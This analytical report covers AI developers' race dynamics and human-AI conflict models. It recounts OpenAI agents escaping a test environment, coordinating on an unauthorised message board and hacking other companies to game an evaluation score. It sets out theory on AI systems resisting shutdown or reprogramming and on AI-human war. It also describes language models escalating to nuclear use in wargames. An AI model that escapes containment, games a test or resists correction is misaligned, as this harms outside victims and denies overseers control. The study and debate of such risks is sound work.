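In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked other companies without OpenAI deciding that they should. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Modal Labs and the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

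For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, describes about 1,200 agents in separate test environments using an unauthorised message board. According to METR's findings as given in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 of them took part in the attack, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

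The incident is good evidence that a developer's systems can break into another company, but poor evidence about whether one developer would gain by attacking another, because the agents were working toward a test score and Hugging Face was not OpenAI's main competitor. The closest match in the earlier models is Schelling's fixed chance that a party attacks irrationally or by mistake, which Brams and Kilgour's duel does not include.

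A victim of an attack like this may not know whether the company's leaders ordered it. Between states, that doubt could lead to retaliation, but a victim in the same country as the company can go to court instead. If developers have to pay for the damage, they will have a financial reason to prevent attacks they did not order.

### Can competing developers bind themselves?

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Without calling for an immediate slowdown, the letter asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement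 quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi).

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the companies had named a forthcoming model it would delay. A company that planned to keep racing could have made the same statement. The developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but two months later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

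Amodei published more specific proposals on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists them: mandatory risk assessments, independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, outside evaluators inside companies, safety thresholds, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic had also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is better evidence of commitment than an essay because it uses up part of the company's lead, though a company that meant to race could probably spare six weeks.

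Other developers also commented the same day, but mostly offered their own ideas. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because small companies cannot absorb the fixed costs of compliance as large ones can. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he had argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders objected instead that slowing down was too little, and wanted to ban superintelligence.

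Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, as the delay at Anthropic shows. Slowing down together is harder, because each company would gain by speeding up while the others waited. An ordinary contract might not solve this commitment problem, since pacts between competitors can break competition law, and a court might punish a pact instead of enforcing it. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses that risk, and Sacks warned against letting the companies form a cartel. Even a legal pact would not bind Chinese developers. Legislation could bind every company in one country, even if the companies asking for it also hoped to burden their smaller competitors.

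### Shrinking the gain from being first

Agreements are easier to keep when there is less to gain by breaking them. Suppose two companies are competing for a prize worth 100. If both keep to an agreed pace, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A company that secretly speeds up raises its chance of winning to 70 percent, but also raises its chance of causing a serious accident by 10 percentage points.

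If the winner takes everything, speeding up gains 0.2 × 100 = 20. Prize-sharing gives part of the prize to the loser, and liability makes a company pay for the accidents it causes. The table shows how the two work together:

| Loser's share of the prize | Gain from speeding up | Payment per accident that removes the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 15 | 14 | 140 |
| 30 | 8 | 80 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

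Liability alone would have to be twice the prize, which the winner could not pay out of its winnings. If the loser receives 30, a payment of 80 is enough, though that is still more than the 70 the winner keeps. It also matters who receives the 30, because if the winner gave it to the public instead of the loser, a party would still gain 14 by speeding up.

Tan also treats the two remedies as complementary, and mentions one way to share the prize, the windfall clause, which is a promise to give away part of an extraordinary profit. Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts, but Tan argues that liability would still deter developers beforehand, because they cannot know whether an unsafe system would cause total ruin or a smaller disaster that they would survive and have to pay for.

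Companies can make such promises more credibly than states can, as long as courts can still enforce them against the winner. Liability also has supporters who agree on little else. Representative Ro Khanna wants civil and criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), while Sacks argues that existing product liability gives developers a reason to be careful. Sharing profits between competitors is harder to arrange, because it could look like a cartel and would weaken the motive to do useful research.

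### If people and AI systems had to bargain

The agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued an aim that their owner had not approved. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) asks what would happen if much more capable systems did this on a large scale. He applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems that can plan strategically, have roughly human-level power and have goals that conflict with people's. If the systems were vastly stronger than people, they would lose almost nothing by fighting, and the model would not apply.

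Goldstein thinks that people and AI systems could easily fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. If both sides give the AI systems a 30 percent chance of winning, war is worth 0.24 to the AI systems and 0.56 to people, and a deal is possible. If the AI systems instead put their chance at 60 percent, war is worth 0.48 to them and still 0.56 to people. The two values add up to 1.04, which is more than there is to divide, so no division satisfies both.

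At this level of destruction, a deal is impossible if the two sides' estimates of the odds of victory differ by more than 25 percentage points. Goldstein expects large disagreements because test scores do not translate into odds of victory, people and AI systems have never fought a war, and AI systems can behave unpredictably in new settings. People may also be overconfident, and either side may bluff. An AI system could correct people's estimates by showing what it can do, but doing so might give them a reason to attack before it became stronger.

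Even if both sides agreed on the odds today, those odds could change quickly. Goldstein points to growth in data and computing power, abilities that appear suddenly, and AI systems that improve other AI systems. The two sides could also be bargaining over power itself. An AI system that accepts an off-switch weakens its position in every later negotiation, and people weaken theirs if they let it improve itself. A state faces the same problem when handing over a mountain pass would make it lose the next war.

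Once fighting began, the two sides might also struggle to limit it. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or territory of their own, and their data centres may stand in human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica.

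Some people doubt that bargaining is the right comparison. One reader of *Will AI and humanity go to war*, an online introduction to the paper, objected that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane and that an AI disaster might be more like one. A deal also requires a party whose aims last long enough for it to keep its word, but developers often replace their models, and the next version may have different aims. Copies of a model can also disagree. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents coordinated, which supports Goldstein's view that AI systems could act together without a government. But about 500 of the 1,200 did not join the attack, so it is unclear who could have made a promise for them all.

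### Could legal rights make peace pay?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law pushes people and AI systems towards conflict. An AI system is its developer's property, and a developer that finds the system's goals unsatisfactory will want to shut it down or reprogram it. A capable system would foresee this and resist. In their model, each side then does best by permanently disabling the other, even though both would prefer peace. Threatening to punish the AI system does little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

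Salib and Goldstein reject a legal right not to be shut down because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful, and because it helps one side only at the other's expense. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. An AI system could then provide a cancer cure in return for computing power to use for its own goals. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since the destroyed side could not sue, but billions of small trades could give each side a reason not to destroy the other.

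The gains from trade needed to prevent an attack depend on how likely the attack is to succeed. Suppose people and AI systems each hold half of resources worth 1, and an AI attack has an 80 percent chance of taking everything and otherwise leaves the AI systems with nothing. Without trade, attacking is worth 0.8 to the AI systems and peace is worth 0.5. If the two sides split the gains from trade equally, those gains must be worth at least 0.6 to prevent an attack. If the attack is certain to succeed, they must be worth at least 1, which would double the two sides' total resources.

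The proposal therefore depends on people continuing to offer something valuable. Salib and Goldstein reply that even if AI systems become better at every task, people may keep a comparative advantage, meaning that both sides gain if people do the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Trading with people would then be better for AI systems than ignoring them, but taking the land and energy people use could be better still. Property rights could also worsen the problem of shifting power, because an AI system could spend its earnings on becoming stronger. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights would not rule out a catastrophic conflict.

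### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Experiments can show how current AI systems behave when they play armed rivals. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games across seven scenarios. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some actions accidentally escalated further than the model had chosen.

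At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, usually on a limited scale. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident and once because Gemini chose it. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when games had deadlines. It was restrained in open-ended games and lost all four against other models, but it escalated sharply in games with a deadline and won six of eight. If deadlines made no difference, a gap in win rates this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused the change. If the effect is real, it supports the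 doubt about stable aims, because an observer who had seen only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged how the model would act under a deadline.

The games are much weaker evidence about preemption. In the scenario designed to test it, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that hesitating meant annihilation, so a model that attacked was following the logic it had been given. Even so, Claude at one point recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated.

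The rules also rewarded escalation in every scenario, because the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Both actions took effect at the same time, so a strike could not prevent the other side's action that turn, and the games therefore left out the main danger in the sequential duel. A better test of preemption would leave out the claim that going first wins, tell the models what each outcome is worth, and vary only whether a successful strike prevents a reply.
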